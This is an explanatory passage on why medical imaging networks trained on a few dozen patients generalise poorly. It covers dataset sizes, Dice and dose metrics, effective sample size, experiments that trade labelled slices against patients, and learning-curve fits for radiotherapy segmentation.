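# Training medical imaging networks on a few dozen patients: what limits generalisation

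## What does a medical imaging network learn from, and why are patients scarce?

A medical imaging network is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called weights. It turns a scan into something a clinician would otherwise make by hand, such as the outline of an organ or tumour, or a map of the radiation dose a cancer patient should receive. Developers give the network past scans together with the outlines or dose maps that clinicians made for them, and adjust the weights until its output comes close to the clinicians' work. They often have scans from only 20 to 100 patients, whereas public collections of ordinary photographs contain billions of images.

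### Patients, volumes, slices and voxels

Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many directions, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio waves. Both can produce a stack of cross-sections through the body. One such stack from one patient is called a volume, and each cross-section is called a slice. A slice is a grid of small cells. Because the slice has thickness, each cell is a small box of tissue, called a voxel, for which the scanner stores a number.

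Suppose a hospital collects one CT volume from each of 30 patients, and each volume has 100 slices of 512 by 512 voxels. The hospital then has 3,000 images and about 786 million voxels, but they come from only 30 people.

Published counts can refer to any of these levels. According to *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 public medical imaging datasets, the large public chest CT collection CT-RATE has 50,188 volumes. These come from 25,692 scans of 21,304 patients. The gap between the published count and the number of patients can be much wider in smaller datasets. The *DoseRAD2026 Challenge dataset* (2026), which supports research on computing the dose from a known beam, offers 40,500 photon beams and 81,000 narrow proton beams for training. They come from 75 patients, with 540 photon beams and 1,080 proton beams per patient.

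Developers can also create more training examples by augmentation, which means making altered copies of existing cases, for example by rotating them. *Attention 3D UNET for dose distribution prediction of high‐dose‐rate brachytherapy* used 73 treatment plans from 37 cervical cancer patients. Rotation and shifting increased the 59 development plans to 236.

### Where the two tasks enter radiotherapy

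Radiotherapy planning uses both kinds of network. *Automating RT Planning at Scale* (Gao, Diallo and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow that starts with a CT scan. Clinicians then outline the target, which is the tumour plus a safety margin, and the organs at risk, which are nearby healthy organs that the treatment should spare. A physician prescribes the dose, a planner chooses the beams, software works out a first plan, and the physician reviews it before further rounds of refinement. The whole process takes 3 to 6 hours of active work over one to five days.

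The outlining step uses segmentation, which means labelling every voxel, for example as "liver", "tumour" or "neither". The labelled voxels together form the outline.

Dose prediction happens after the outlines are drawn and before the machine's settings are chosen. The network takes the CT volume and the outlines and estimates the dose that a good plan would deliver to each voxel. Optimisation software then searches for machine settings that come close to that estimate. *Learning the Dose Manifold* (Boyer-Chammard, Vauclin and colleagues, 2026) uses the predicted dose as a ceiling for healthy tissue and takes the tumour's dose directly from the prescription. Errors in the prediction therefore carry over into the treatment. If the network predicts too little dose to the spinal cord, the software searches for settings that give a lower dose there than the machine can achieve.

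### Measuring an outline: the Dice score

Researchers usually judge a segmentation by its Dice score, which compares the network's outline A with a clinician's outline B:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The top line is twice the volume that the two outlines share, and the bottom line is the sum of their volumes. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. If each outline encloses 100 ml and they share 80 ml, the score is 160/200, or 0.80. A "Dice point" is one hundredth, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.82 is a gain of two points. Some papers instead report intersection over union, which divides the shared volume by the total volume that the two outlines cover together. In the same example it is 80/120, or 0.67, so the two scores are not interchangeable.

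The same drawing error lowers the Dice score far more for a small organ than for a large one. If the outline of a sphere with a radius of 30 mm is drawn 1 mm too tight all the way round, the Dice score is 0.95. For a sphere with a radius of 5 mm, roughly the size of the lens of the eye, the same error gives a score of 0.68. Many papers therefore also report a distance in millimetres. The mean surface distance is the average gap between the two outlines, and the 95th percentile Hausdorff distance is the gap that only the worst 5% of surface points exceed.

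All of these measure agreement with one clinician's drawing, and another expert might have drawn something else. Wahid, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Horizons in Radiation Therapy Auto-Contouring*, point out that a structure, especially a tumour, may have several clinically acceptable outlines, and that overlap scores correlate only weakly with the dose a patient receives. A gain of one Dice point on a salivary gland probably would not change a patient's treatment.

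### Measuring a dose map

The unit of radiation dose is the gray (Gy), one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. The simplest error measure for a dose map is the mean absolute error, which averages the absolute difference between predicted and reference dose over all voxels in the body. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, obtained a mean absolute error of 2.5 Gy over 100 head-and-neck patients whose main target was prescribed 70 Gy.

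An average over the whole body can hide an error in the place that matters. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues compared six networks and found that one under-dosed the high-dose target by a median of 2.43 Gy, which its mean absolute error did not reveal. So researchers also compare dose-volume histograms, curves that show what share of an organ's volume receives at least a given dose. Clinical limits are often expressed the same way. For example, no more than 30% of the lung should receive 20 Gy or more.

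The reference dose has the same weakness as the reference outline. Two competent planners can balance covering the tumour against sparing the organs around it differently, so the measured error depends on whose plan is used as the reference.

### How developers train a U-Net

The standard network for segmentation is the U-Net. Xu, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?*, divide it into four parts. An encoder shrinks the image step by step while picking out patterns. A bottleneck holds the compressed result. A decoder enlarges that result to full size. Skip connections carry fine detail directly from encoder to decoder, so the final outline has sharp edges.

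Training starts from random or borrowed weights and repeats a short cycle:

1. The software feeds the network a piece of a scan.
2. The network produces a label or a dose for every voxel in that piece.
3. A formula called the loss turns the difference from the clinician's version into a single number.
4. The software nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

The cycle runs many thousands of times, and the same patients come round again and again.

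Networks usually train on patches, which are blocks cut from the volume, because a full-resolution volume and all the intermediate results may not fit in the memory of a graphics processor. In *Conditional Diffusion Model with Anatomical-Dose Dual Constraints*, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2025) cut CT volumes of 96 by 128 by 144 voxels into blocks of 32 by 32 by 24. Neighbouring blocks overlap by 8 voxels in each direction, and the software blends the overlaps when it reassembles the output to avoid visible seams. Patches also help because a small organ may fill only a tiny fraction of a scan, and cropping around it keeps the network from seeing almost nothing but background. The alternative is to coarsen the scan until all of it fits in memory. Brodeur and colleagues used volumes of 128 by 128 by 128 voxels, one patient at a time.

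A U-Net's user has to make many decisions, such as how large the patches should be, how many layers the network needs and how to rescale scans with different slice thicknesses. nnU-Net is a software framework that makes these decisions automatically. It uses fixed rules to set the rescaling, patch size, network depth and number of patches per step from the image sizes, voxel spacings and intensities in a dataset. It can then train several versions, some on slices and some on volumes, and choose between them by cross-validation, which repeats the training with a different part of the data held out each time. Wahid and colleagues call it a de facto standard for outlining projects. *A universal framework for IMRT dose prediction* adapted it to predict dose maps by making it output a continuous number for each voxel instead of a label.

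Every voxel in a patch contributes to the loss, so 30 patients supply a very large number of small corrections. Wahid and colleagues see this as a reason why a modest number of patients can be enough. But voxels from the same patient resemble each other, so Brodeur and colleagues treat patients, not voxels, as the interchangeable observations in their statistics.

### Training, validation and test sets

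A network can fit its training patients very closely and still do badly on the next one. Hospitals need generalisation, which is good performance on patients the network has never seen. To measure it, researchers divide their patients into three groups. They use the training set to fit the weights, the validation set to choose between versions of the network, and the test set to measure the final version's performance. This measurement is fair only if nobody has used the test patients to make any earlier choice. A patient-level split keeps all the images of one person in the same group.

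OpenKBP is a public dose-prediction dataset of 340 head-and-neck patients, with 200 for training, 40 for validation and 100 for testing. Brodeur and colleagues saved the weights that gave the lowest error on the 40 validation patients and reported results for the 100 test patients. Few groups have enough patients for a test set of that size. *Physics-Guided Radiotherapy Treatment Planning with Deep Learning* (2025) used 133 prostate patients from one institution, with 104 for training, 16 for validation and 13 for testing, which is too few for precise test results.

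Test patients from the same hospital as the training patients share its scanners, outlining habits and planning style. An external test uses patients from a hospital or scanner that supplied no training data, and is usually harder. Xie and colleagues, for example, trained their network on a public collection and tested it on three cohorts from other institutions, 450 cases in all.

### Why patients are few

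Some diseases are rare, and even common ones yield few patients after the exclusions that a study needs. *Prescription‑dose stratification improves deep learning‑based VMAT dose prediction in locally advanced NSCLC* covered ten years of patients with a common type of lung cancer at one hospital, but ended up with only 72. Of these, 9 were prescribed 54 Gy and the rest 50 or 60 Gy.

Large centres also have few patients for some disease sites. The 871 patients in *A universal framework for IMRT dose prediction* came from one university's radiotherapy database and covered 25 disease sites. Prostate, liver and brain cases made up over half, while sites such as the eye and the bile duct each contributed less than 3%, or at most 26 patients.

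Outlining organs also takes a lot of work. Tang and colleagues describe it as slice-by-slice work for expert radiologists. An expert who outlines ten organs that each span 20 slices draws 200 contours for one patient, and 6,000 for a set of 30. According to *Transfer learning for auto-segmentation of 17 organs-at-risk*, this is why hospitals' own CT sets for segmentation historically had fewer than 50 patients.

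Radiotherapy departments already outline organs for every patient, but they do so for treatment, and the records are messy. Gao and colleagues found 2,597 different names for organs at risk and 336 for targets in a cohort of 702 patients. Clinicians had outlined from 2 to 24 organs per patient. Some clinical plans are also five or ten years old and fall short of what current equipment can achieve. Somebody has to sort all this out by hand, and a department that has treated hundreds of people may be left with a few dozen usable cases.

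Pooling patients from several hospitals would help, but privacy law and ethics review make it difficult, because scans are medical records and each hospital must approve their use. Even pooled datasets may be small, as with the 37 cervical cancer patients mentioned earlier, who came from three institutions. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues assembled data on 900 head-and-neck patients treated between 2018 and 2025 at five centres in three countries. The cohort consists of clinically approved plans for a technique in which the machine rotates around the patient while reshaping the beam, and they believe it is the largest of its kind. Even so, each centre contributed an average of only about 180 patients over eight years.

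### How large the datasets are

Public segmentation sets range from a couple of dozen volumes to tens of thousands. These counts, from Tang and colleagues, include several sets that researchers have used for years as standard tests:

| Dataset | Content | Volumes |
|---|---|---|
| 3D-IRCADb | Liver, CT | 20 |
| CETUS2014 | Heart, ultrasound | 45 |
| PROMISE12 | Prostate, MRI | 50 |
| AAPM-RT-MAC | Head and neck, MRI | 55 |
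| MSSEG-2 | Brain with multiple sclerosis, MRI | 100 |
| ACDC | Heart, MRI | 150 |
| LiTS | Liver, CT | 201 |
| TotalSegmentator | 104 anatomical structures, CT | 1,204 |

Very large collections tend to have lower-quality labels. Experts checked the outlines in TotalSegmentator, whereas sets on the scale of CT-RATE often use software-generated labels with limited human correction. A group with a new question about a particular tumour usually has to build its own set. *Deep learning–based auto-segmentation and RECIST evaluation after concurrent chemoradiotherapy* included 83 patients with advanced liver cancer, 67 of them for training.

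Dose prediction has less public data. Xie and colleagues put the usual training set at under 200 patients. Gao and colleagues put the limit at 1,000 cases for AI in radiotherapy planning generally, and say that most of the good datasets are private. The single-hospital studies fit the lower figure. The prostate network above was trained on 104 patients, and *Predicting voxel-level dose distributions of single-isocenter volumetric modulated arc therapy treatment plan* had 150 plans for cancer that had spread to the brain and used 100 patients for training. OpenKBP, with 200 training patients, was for some years the main public alternative.

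Gao and colleagues automated the planning to produce more plans. Their software takes existing scans with clinical targets and makes a plan in 0.1 to 1 hour. This adds plans but not patients. Their first release has 3,730 plans for 1,622 patients, because each head-and-neck patient received three plans and each lung patient two. The plans also follow one uniform style, unlike those from real hospitals. Xie and colleagues used this release and describe their data as 2,877 cases, which is almost exactly the number of training plans in it, 2,878. Those training plans belong to 1,275 patients.

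## Why do more slices from the same patients add so little?

Slices from one patient resemble each other, so each new slice mostly repeats information from the earlier ones. The same problem arises in surveys that question several members of one household, and statisticians have a formula for it.

### Effective sample size

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average brightness of the liver on CT, and measures it on 100 slices from each of 30 patients. Fat makes a liver darker on CT, so a patient with a fatty liver will have a dark liver on nearly every slice. After the first few slices from that patient, the rest add very little information about the average.

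The 3,000 measurements vary for two reasons: livers differ between patients, and slices differ within a patient. The within-patient correlation, written r, is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between patients. If r is 0, two slices from one patient are no more alike than slices from two strangers. If r is 1, all slices from one patient give the same value. With N patients and m slices from each, the variance of the overall average is

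variance = σ² × [ r/N + (1 − r)/(N × m) ]

where σ² is the variance of a single measurement. Extra slices make m larger, which shrinks only the part on the right. The r/N part depends on the number of patients alone.

An average of n independent measurements has variance σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective sample size, the number of independent measurements that would be worth as much as the correlated ones:

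effective sample size = N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 30 patients, 100 slices each and r = 0.5, the effective sample size is 3,000 / 50.5, or about 59. Doubling the slices to 200 per patient gives 6,000 / 100.5, or about 60, while doubling the patients to 60, still with 100 slices each, gives about 119. Adding slices can never raise the effective sample size above N/r, which is 60 for 30 patients, and five slices per patient already bring it to 50.

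The value 0.5 is only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Within-patient correlation r | 30 patients, 100 slices each | 30 patients, 200 slices each | 60 patients, 100 slices each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,508 | 2,007 | 3,015 |
| 0.1 | 275 | 287 | 550 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 60 | 119 |
| 0.9 | 33 | 33 | 67 |

Extra slices still help when a quantity hardly differs between patients (the top row), but they add almost nothing once r reaches 0.1.

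This formula describes the precision of an average. It is only an analogy for network training, because a network fits a complicated function and no single r applies to everything it has to learn. The formula also treats any two slices from a patient as equally alike, although neighbouring slices are more alike than distant ones. It still suggests that accuracy should level off quickly as slices are added and keep rising as patients are added, which researchers can test.

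Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) argue in *M3-Score* that the number of people determines how much information a set of slices holds. The paper presents a method for scoring artificially generated scans against real ones, using a brain MRI collection with 38,781 slices from 1,251 people. Public collections usually list files in patient order, so the first 500 slices of this one would cover only 17 people. Nishankar and colleagues instead draw one slice from each person before taking a second from anyone, which gives them 500 slices from 500 people.

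### Early experiments with a fixed labelling budget

The obvious test is to spread a fixed number of labelled images over few or many patients and compare the resulting networks. Lahiri, Jain and colleagues (2018), in *Retinal Vessel Segmentation under Extreme Low Annotation*, did this with small patches that experts had labelled in photographs of the back of the eye. A network trained on 500 patches from 15 photographs found blood vessels better than one trained on 1,000 patches from only 10 photographs, scoring 0.85 against 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

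Zharov, Baumbach and Heuveline (2023), in *Optimizing the Procedure of CT Segmentation Labeling*, ran a more systematic version on brain tumours, hearts and livers. They distinguished a dataset's diversity, which is how well it covers the variety of patients, from its completeness, which is how densely it covers the small variations in between. They approximated diversity by the share of volumes used and completeness by the share of slices used from each volume. They trained the same two-dimensional U-Net every time and repeated the chosen slices until each run had the same number of training images, so training was not shorter on small datasets.

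Zharov and colleagues found that, for the same number of labelled slices, using a fifth of the slices from every volume worked much better than using every slice from a fifth of the volumes. Diversity was worth prioritising at every labelling budget they tried. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't fully separate diversity from small variations, because removing volumes also removes some of those variations. They also found a limit to the advantage of spreading labels thinly, because inaccurate outlines did more damage than a lack of diversity until the outlines overlapped the correct ones by about 90%.

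### Four tasks, two kinds of network

Zhang, Kramer and Mazurowski (2025) ran the fullest experiment so far in *How to Select Slices for Annotation*. They took three public datasets with complete outlines and hid some of the outlines to simulate partial annotation. The four tasks were to outline liver tumours on CT (96 training volumes), the whole breast and its fibroglandular tissue on MRI (72 volumes for each), and stroke damage on brain MRI (500 volumes).

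For each task they kept an eighth, a quarter, half or all of the training volumes, and within each volume they kept the outlines on 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the slices. They trained both 2D networks, which process one slice at a time, and 3D networks, which process blocks of a volume. They trained nine networks for every combination and averaged the scores. Test volumes kept their full outlines. The score was intersection over union, not Dice.

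Four of the combinations label the same number of slices, a tenth of all the slices in the training set, but spread them over more and more volumes from left to right in the table.

| Task | Network | 1/8 of volumes, 80% of slices | 1/4 of volumes, 40% of slices | 1/2 of volumes, 20% of slices | All volumes, 10% of slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumour | 2D | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
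| Liver tumour | 3D | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Whole breast | 2D | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Whole breast | 3D | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Fibroglandular tissue | 2D | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Fibroglandular tissue | 3D | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Stroke damage | 2D | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Stroke damage | 3D | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

In seven of the eight rows, using every volume gives the best result. The score nearly doubles for liver tumours but barely changes for the whole breast in 2D. The breast is large and has a smooth, clear edge, and nine volumes were almost enough. That 2D network also started from weights trained on other images, whereas all the 3D networks started from scratch, so the table is a poor guide to whether 2D or 3D is better.

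The liver tumour results also include the comparison the formula suggests, between labelling more slices and adding volumes. With 12 volumes, Zhang and colleagues found that the 2D score was 0.30 both with 5% of the slices labelled and with 80%, which required sixteen times as many outlines. The score peaked at 0.34 with 20% of the slices. Doubling the volumes to 24 while labelling only 5% of the slices gave 0.35, so about 460 labelled slices from 24 volumes produced a higher score than about 3,700 from 12. With all 96 volumes, labelling 5% of the slices gave 0.487, against 0.496 for labelling every slice.

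A department with only 24 suitable patients cannot label fewer slices from more patients. With the number of volumes fixed at 24, the 2D score was 0.35 with 5% of the slices labelled, 0.39 with 10% and 0.41 with 80%. Most of the gain came from the first 10% of slices. After that, an expert's time would be better spent finding and outlining a 25th patient, if there is one.

Zhang and colleagues found that it made little difference whether they chose slices to label at regular intervals, at random, or with an algorithm that looks for the most representative ones. No method was consistently best. However, they applied the algorithm separately within each volume, so it could not skip an uninformative patient.

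Two assumptions in the experiment favour using more volumes. The first is that every slice takes the same amount of work to label. In practice, an expert who has found an organ can outline it faster on neighbouring slices, so the same number of hours would yield more labelled slices if they came from fewer volumes. The second is that additional volumes are free, which they rarely are. For liver tumours, the advantage of more volumes is large enough to remain after a substantial correction for these assumptions, but for the breast it may not be.

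### The exception: stroke damage in 3D

The last row of the table is an exception. When Zhang and colleagues spread the labels over all 500 brain volumes, the 3D network scored 0.21, half of what it reached with 250 volumes and twice as many labelled slices in each. With 5% of the slices labelled, the network learned nothing usable, whatever the number of volumes. Labelling more slices per volume kept helping well beyond the point where the other tasks had levelled off. With all 500 volumes, the score rose from 0.21 at 10% of the slices to 0.47 at 20%, 0.54 at 40% and 0.58 at 80%.

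The 2D network did not have this problem. For some budgets it did as well with half the volumes as with all of them, but the differences were smaller than the spread between repeated runs. This fits the general pattern, described in *Optimization in Sparse 2D to Dense 3D Weakly Supervised Learning* (2026), that 2D networks can learn from a few labelled slices per volume while 3D networks usually need dense labels.

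Zhang and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Stroke damage differs very little in brightness from the tissue next to it, so a network has to use information from a wide area to recognise it. UNETR, the 3D network they used for this task, may do this badly when labels are sparse. In preliminary runs with a different 3D network, the usual advantage of more volumes seemed to return.

Another of their experiments suggests a simpler contributing cause. When they weighted the selection towards slices containing stroke damage, UNETR scored 0.45 with 5% of the slices labelled and 0.52 with 10%. A stroke may affect only a small part of the brain, and if the labelled slices mostly miss it, the network has almost no examples of what it is supposed to find. When Zharov and colleagues advise spreading labels over many volumes, they similarly warn that some structures need a minimum number of slices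 before every part of them is represented.

### How much one slice reveals about the next

In the formula, extra slices add little because they are alike, and that similarity can be measured. Zhang and colleagues also trained software to fill in missing outlines by following a structure from a labelled slice to its neighbours. Starting from 5% of the slices, the completed outlines had an intersection over union with the experts' own of 0.97 for the whole breast and 0.91 for liver tumours. For these structures, an expert who outlines the remaining 95% by hand is mostly drawing what the software could have worked out. The overlap was only 0.64 for fibroglandular tissue, which branches, and 0.56 for stroke damage.

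Extra slices were valuable for stroke damage in 3D, but the other harder target, fibroglandular tissue, followed the general rule and did best with more volumes. Predictability therefore doesn't fully explain when extra slices help, because a structure can change a lot from slice to slice and still differ more from one woman to the next.

In *Rethinking Barely-Supervised Volumetric Medical Image Segmentation from an Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Perspective*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled only one, two, four or eight slices in an entire training set, either all in one scan or each in a different scan. Spreading the labels across scans worked better for both targets, the left atrium (a chamber of the heart) and brain tumours. When all the labels were in one scan, additional slices hardly helped with the atrium, whose shape is much the same from slice to slice. They helped more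 with brain tumours, which have an irregular mixture of parts.

The network also trained on unlabelled scans from all the other patients, so the experiment measures the value of additional outlines. Additional patients are probably more valuable than this result indicates.

Small patches have the same problem as slices. In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) ran more than 7,500 nnU-Net trainings to study active learning, in which software chooses which pieces of a scan an expert should label next. A common method picks the patches the current network is least certain about. With small labelling budgets, it picked many near-identical patches and was among the worst methods on three of the four datasets, sometimes doing worse than random choice. Adding some randomness made the patches more varied, and those versions never did significantly worse than plain random choice.

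For microscope images of tissue, *Slide-Level Active Learning Reduces Annotation Burden in H&E images* (2026) extends the idea by having the software choose whole patients, so that the training set covers more of the variation between them.

### More tiles or more animals?

*PIGMENT* (Ambastha, Dadashkarimi and colleagues, 2026) is a small study that varied both the number of images and the number of animals, so it can look like useful evidence here. It trained a network to find injured nerve fibres in stained slices of pig brain. The data came from four tissue sections from three pigs, cut into 525 small square images called tiles, with 420 used for training and 105 for testing. The detection rate is the share of the marked fibres that the network found.

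| Training data | Tiles | Detection rate | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig 1 (one section) | 180 | 0.810 | 0.676 |
| Pigs 1 and 2 (three sections) | 312 | 0.806 | 0.690 |
| Pigs 1 and 3 (two sections) | 288 | 0.850 | 0.695 |
| Pigs 1, 2 and 3 (four sections) | 420 | 0.803 | 0.675 |

The best network was trained on 288 tiles, and the largest training set did no better than one from a single pig. Ambastha and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the composition of a training set may matter as much as its size. But it is weak evidence that adding animals helps more than adding tiles. The 312-tile set also covered two animals and did not improve the detection rate, and neither did the set with all three animals.

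The test tiles came from the same four tissue sections as the training tiles, and images that share a patient or animal with the training set tend to get inflated scores. The most useful comparison is therefore on pig 2, which contributed nothing to two of the four training sets. Adding pig 3 to pig 1 raised the detection rate on pig 2's sections from 0.83 to 0.86 and from 0.64 to 0.75. A second animal seems to help, but the evidence comes from only three pigs, and Ambastha and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating.

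### What a network can learn from extra slices

Extra slices from the same patient help a network learn what varies within one body. A single scan contains many examples of an organ's edge against fat, muscle or air, and of the texture of normal tissue at a given scanner setting. Lüth and colleagues found evidence of this in kidney scans. When patches were chosen at random but mostly steered towards organs and tumours, the networks marked many other things as kidney or tumour, because the training patches covered too little of the background. More patches from other parts of the same scans would have helped. On scans of the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, methods that concentrated on borders and other uncertain regions did well because the difficult task there is finding the line between its front and back parts.

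Other things are constant throughout a scan, so adding slices doesn't vary them. A patient has one age, one body shape and one surgical history, and a missing left kidney is missing on every slice. A tumour may appear on 30 slices, but they all show the same tumour. The scanner and its settings are also normally fixed for the whole volume, though hospitals use many different scanners and settings. The 231 training cases in *Automatic lung segmentation in routine imaging is primarily a data diversity problem* (2020), collected from ordinary hospital work, included 22 different combinations of scanner manufacturer, slice thickness and image-sharpening filter.

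Augmentation can imitate some of the natural differences between patients, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that it cannot replace them. Additional treatment plans for the same patient also add no new anatomy.

Very few patients are enough for tasks in which patients barely differ. *Standardized CycleGAN training for unsupervised stain adaptation in invasive carcinoma classification* (2023) trained networks to recolour microscope images of breast tissue so that they look as if another hospital had stained them. The colour of a stain depends mainly on the laboratory. For two of the three hospitals, training patches from 2 slides worked as well as patches from 75. For the third, using fewer than 10 slides gave worse results, possibly because its staining was less consistent.

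In the same experiments, the benefit of adding patches levelled off. For one hospital, going from 100 to 1,000 patches cut the mismatch between recoloured and real images from 310 to 110, but going to 10,000 cut it only to 107.

Adding patients from the same source also has limits. *Towards Large-Scale Training of Pathology Foundation Models* (2024) trained general-purpose networks on increasing numbers of microscope slides and found that the gains shrank as the number grew. The additional slides mainly improved results on data similar to the training set. The paper concludes that better results on unfamiliar data require slides from other hospitals and from more types of tissue and cancer.

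## How does segmentation accuracy change as patients are added?

Accuracy usually rises steeply over the first few dozen patients and then more and more slowly. For a large organ with a clear edge, it may nearly level off by 50 patients, while for small tumours it may still be rising at 300. Researchers study this with a learning curve, which plots a network's score on test patients against the number of patients in its training set.

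### Measuring the curve

A team sets aside a fixed group of test patients and draws training sets of increasing size from the rest. It trains the same network from scratch on each set and scores every version on the test patients. The network design, augmentation and training settings have to stay the same, or the accuracy curve will mix their effects with the effect of the extra patients.

Accuracy at each size depends partly on which patients are drawn, especially when the sets are small. To account for this, *Scanner agnostic large-scale evaluation of MS lesion delineation tool for clinical MRI*, which tested software for outlining the brain damage of multiple sclerosis, drew five subsets at each of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the training data, keeping the mix of scanners the same. Most of the curves in this section seem to rest on a single draw per size, so a small bump or dip may be due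 to chance.

### Two formulas

The older of the two usual formulas is the inverse power law:

D(x) = a − b × x^(−c)

Here D(x) is the score with x training patients, a is the ceiling the score approaches, and b and c are positive numbers that set how far below the ceiling the curve starts and how fast it climbs. Doubling the number of patients always shrinks the gap to the ceiling by the same factor. If c is 0.5, halving the gap takes four times as many patients.

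The other formula is the exponential plateau:

D(x) = D_M − (D_M − D_0) × e^(−kx)

D_M is the ceiling, D_0 is the score at the bottom of the curve, and k sets how fast the score rises. In this formula, the gap between the score and D_M halves with every 0.693/k patients added, whether the team already has 50 patients or 500.

To fit either formula, software searches for the values of the unknown numbers that make the squared differences between the curve and the measured scores add up to the smallest total. The trouble is that both formulas can fit the same measurements and then part ways. Suppose a network scores 0.70 with 25 patients and 0.80 with 100, and its ceiling is 0.90:

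| Training patients | Inverse power law | Exponential plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 1,600 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Between 25 and 100 patients, the exponential and power-law curves differ by at most about two Dice points, a gap that a small study could easily miss. But the exponential curve comes within 0.01 of the ceiling at about 350 patients, while the power law does so only at 10,000. In a real study the ceiling is also unknown, which makes the forecast even less certain.

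Cho, Lee and colleagues (2015) made an early test of such a forecast in *How Much Data Is Needed*. They trained a network to recognise which of six body regions a CT slice came from, using 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 images per region, and repeated each run ten times. They fitted an inverse power law with the ceiling fixed at 100%, and gave the two largest sizes 100 and 150 times the weight of the others because those results varied less. The curve predicted 98% accuracy with 1,000 images per region. The network reached 97.25%, which is close but means over a third more mistakes than predicted. Cho and colleagues also estimated that 99.5% accuracy would take 4,092 images per region. If mistakes kept falling at the predicted rate from the measured level, it would take nearer 5,700. These figures count images, not patients, so they don't show how many patients a study needs.

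Gottlich, Gregory and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Dataset Size and Medical Image Modality*, trained nnU-Net on 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300 scans to outline kidneys and kidney tumours. They fitted an exponential plateau to the Dice scores, then refitted it without the largest datasets to test their forecasts. For tumours on MRI, the fitted ceiling was 0.76 with all six sizes and also without the largest, but 0.71 without the two largest. A team that had stopped collecting at 200 scans would have expected never to exceed 0.71, but the network trained on 300 scans scored 0.76. For tumours on CT, the three fits gave ceilings of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83, so leaving out the larger datasets changed the forecast much less.

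### Organs in the head and neck

The best-known curve of segmentation accuracy against number of patients in radiotherapy comes from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of training sample size on deep learning-based organ auto-segmentation*. They had 1,160 head-and-neck patients, set aside 200 for testing, and trained on eleven sets of different sizes drawn from the other 960. For most organs, 40 patients were enough to reach 95% of the network's best Dice score at any training-set size. The eye lenses and optic nerves, which are very small, needed 200.

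The 95% mark is lenient, since a network passes it at 0.76 if the best score is 0.80. Six organs scored best with 800 training patients and the others with 600 or 400, so some organs did slightly worse when the training set grew further. An inverse power law cannot describe this decline because it never falls, although Fang and colleagues found that it fitted most organs to within 0.01. Wahid and colleagues suggest that inconsistent outlines in the larger sets may have caused the decline, but chance is at least as likely an explanation. In *How Many Sample Sizes Are Appropriate for Deep Learning Based Auto Segmentation*, an earlier conference abstract on what appears to be the same group of patients, Yingtao, Hu and colleagues (2019) reported average Dice scores of 0.7579, 0.7666, 0.7669 and 0.7673 with 200, 400, 600 and 800 patients. The last three differ by less than 0.001, so very small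 chance variations could reorder the scores of single organs.

Henderson, van Herk and Vasquez Osorio (2023), in *The Impact of Training Dataset Size and Ensemble Inference Strategies*, also varied the number of training scans, using a 3D network and measuring distances between outlines instead of Dice scores. They took 1,215 CT scans from one institution, kept 215 for testing, and trained on 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 800 or 1,000 of the rest. The network outlined the brainstem, the spinal cord in the neck and the parotid glands (the largest salivary glands). Its outlines improved steadily up to 250 scans and very little after that.

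Fang's figure of 40 patients and Henderson's of 250 differ mostly because they use different standards. Fang's is the number at which the score comes within 5% of its best, and Henderson's is the number at which further improvement becomes hard to see. By Henderson's standard, Fang's network also needed a few hundred patients. In the conference abstract, the average Dice score rose by 0.9 points between 200 and 400 patients and by less than 0.1 between 400 and 800.

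### Combining several networks

Henderson and colleagues also tested an easy way to get more out of a small dataset. At each training-set size they ran a five-fold cross-validation, which produced five networks trained on different but overlapping parts of the data. Teams usually keep only the best of the five, but an ensemble combines the outputs of all of them, for example by a majority vote on each voxel.

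Three of the four ensemble methods gave significantly better outlines than the best single network at every dataset size, and the improvement was largest with the fewest scans. Majority voting and summing the networks' probabilities for each voxel did best. STAPLE, which estimates how reliable each outline is before merging them, did worst. It overestimated organ volume by 1.55 cm³ on average, compared with 0.11 cm³ for majority voting.

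When networks are trained on little data, many of their mistakes depend on which patients were in the training set, and combining the predictions of several networks partly cancels these mistakes. Combining networks probably also helps because it makes use of more patients. In a five-fold cross-validation on 25 scans, each network trains on at most 20 scans, but the five together train on all 25. Using five networks takes five times as much computing, both for training and for each new patient, but this matters little when the training set is small.

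### Lesions and tumours

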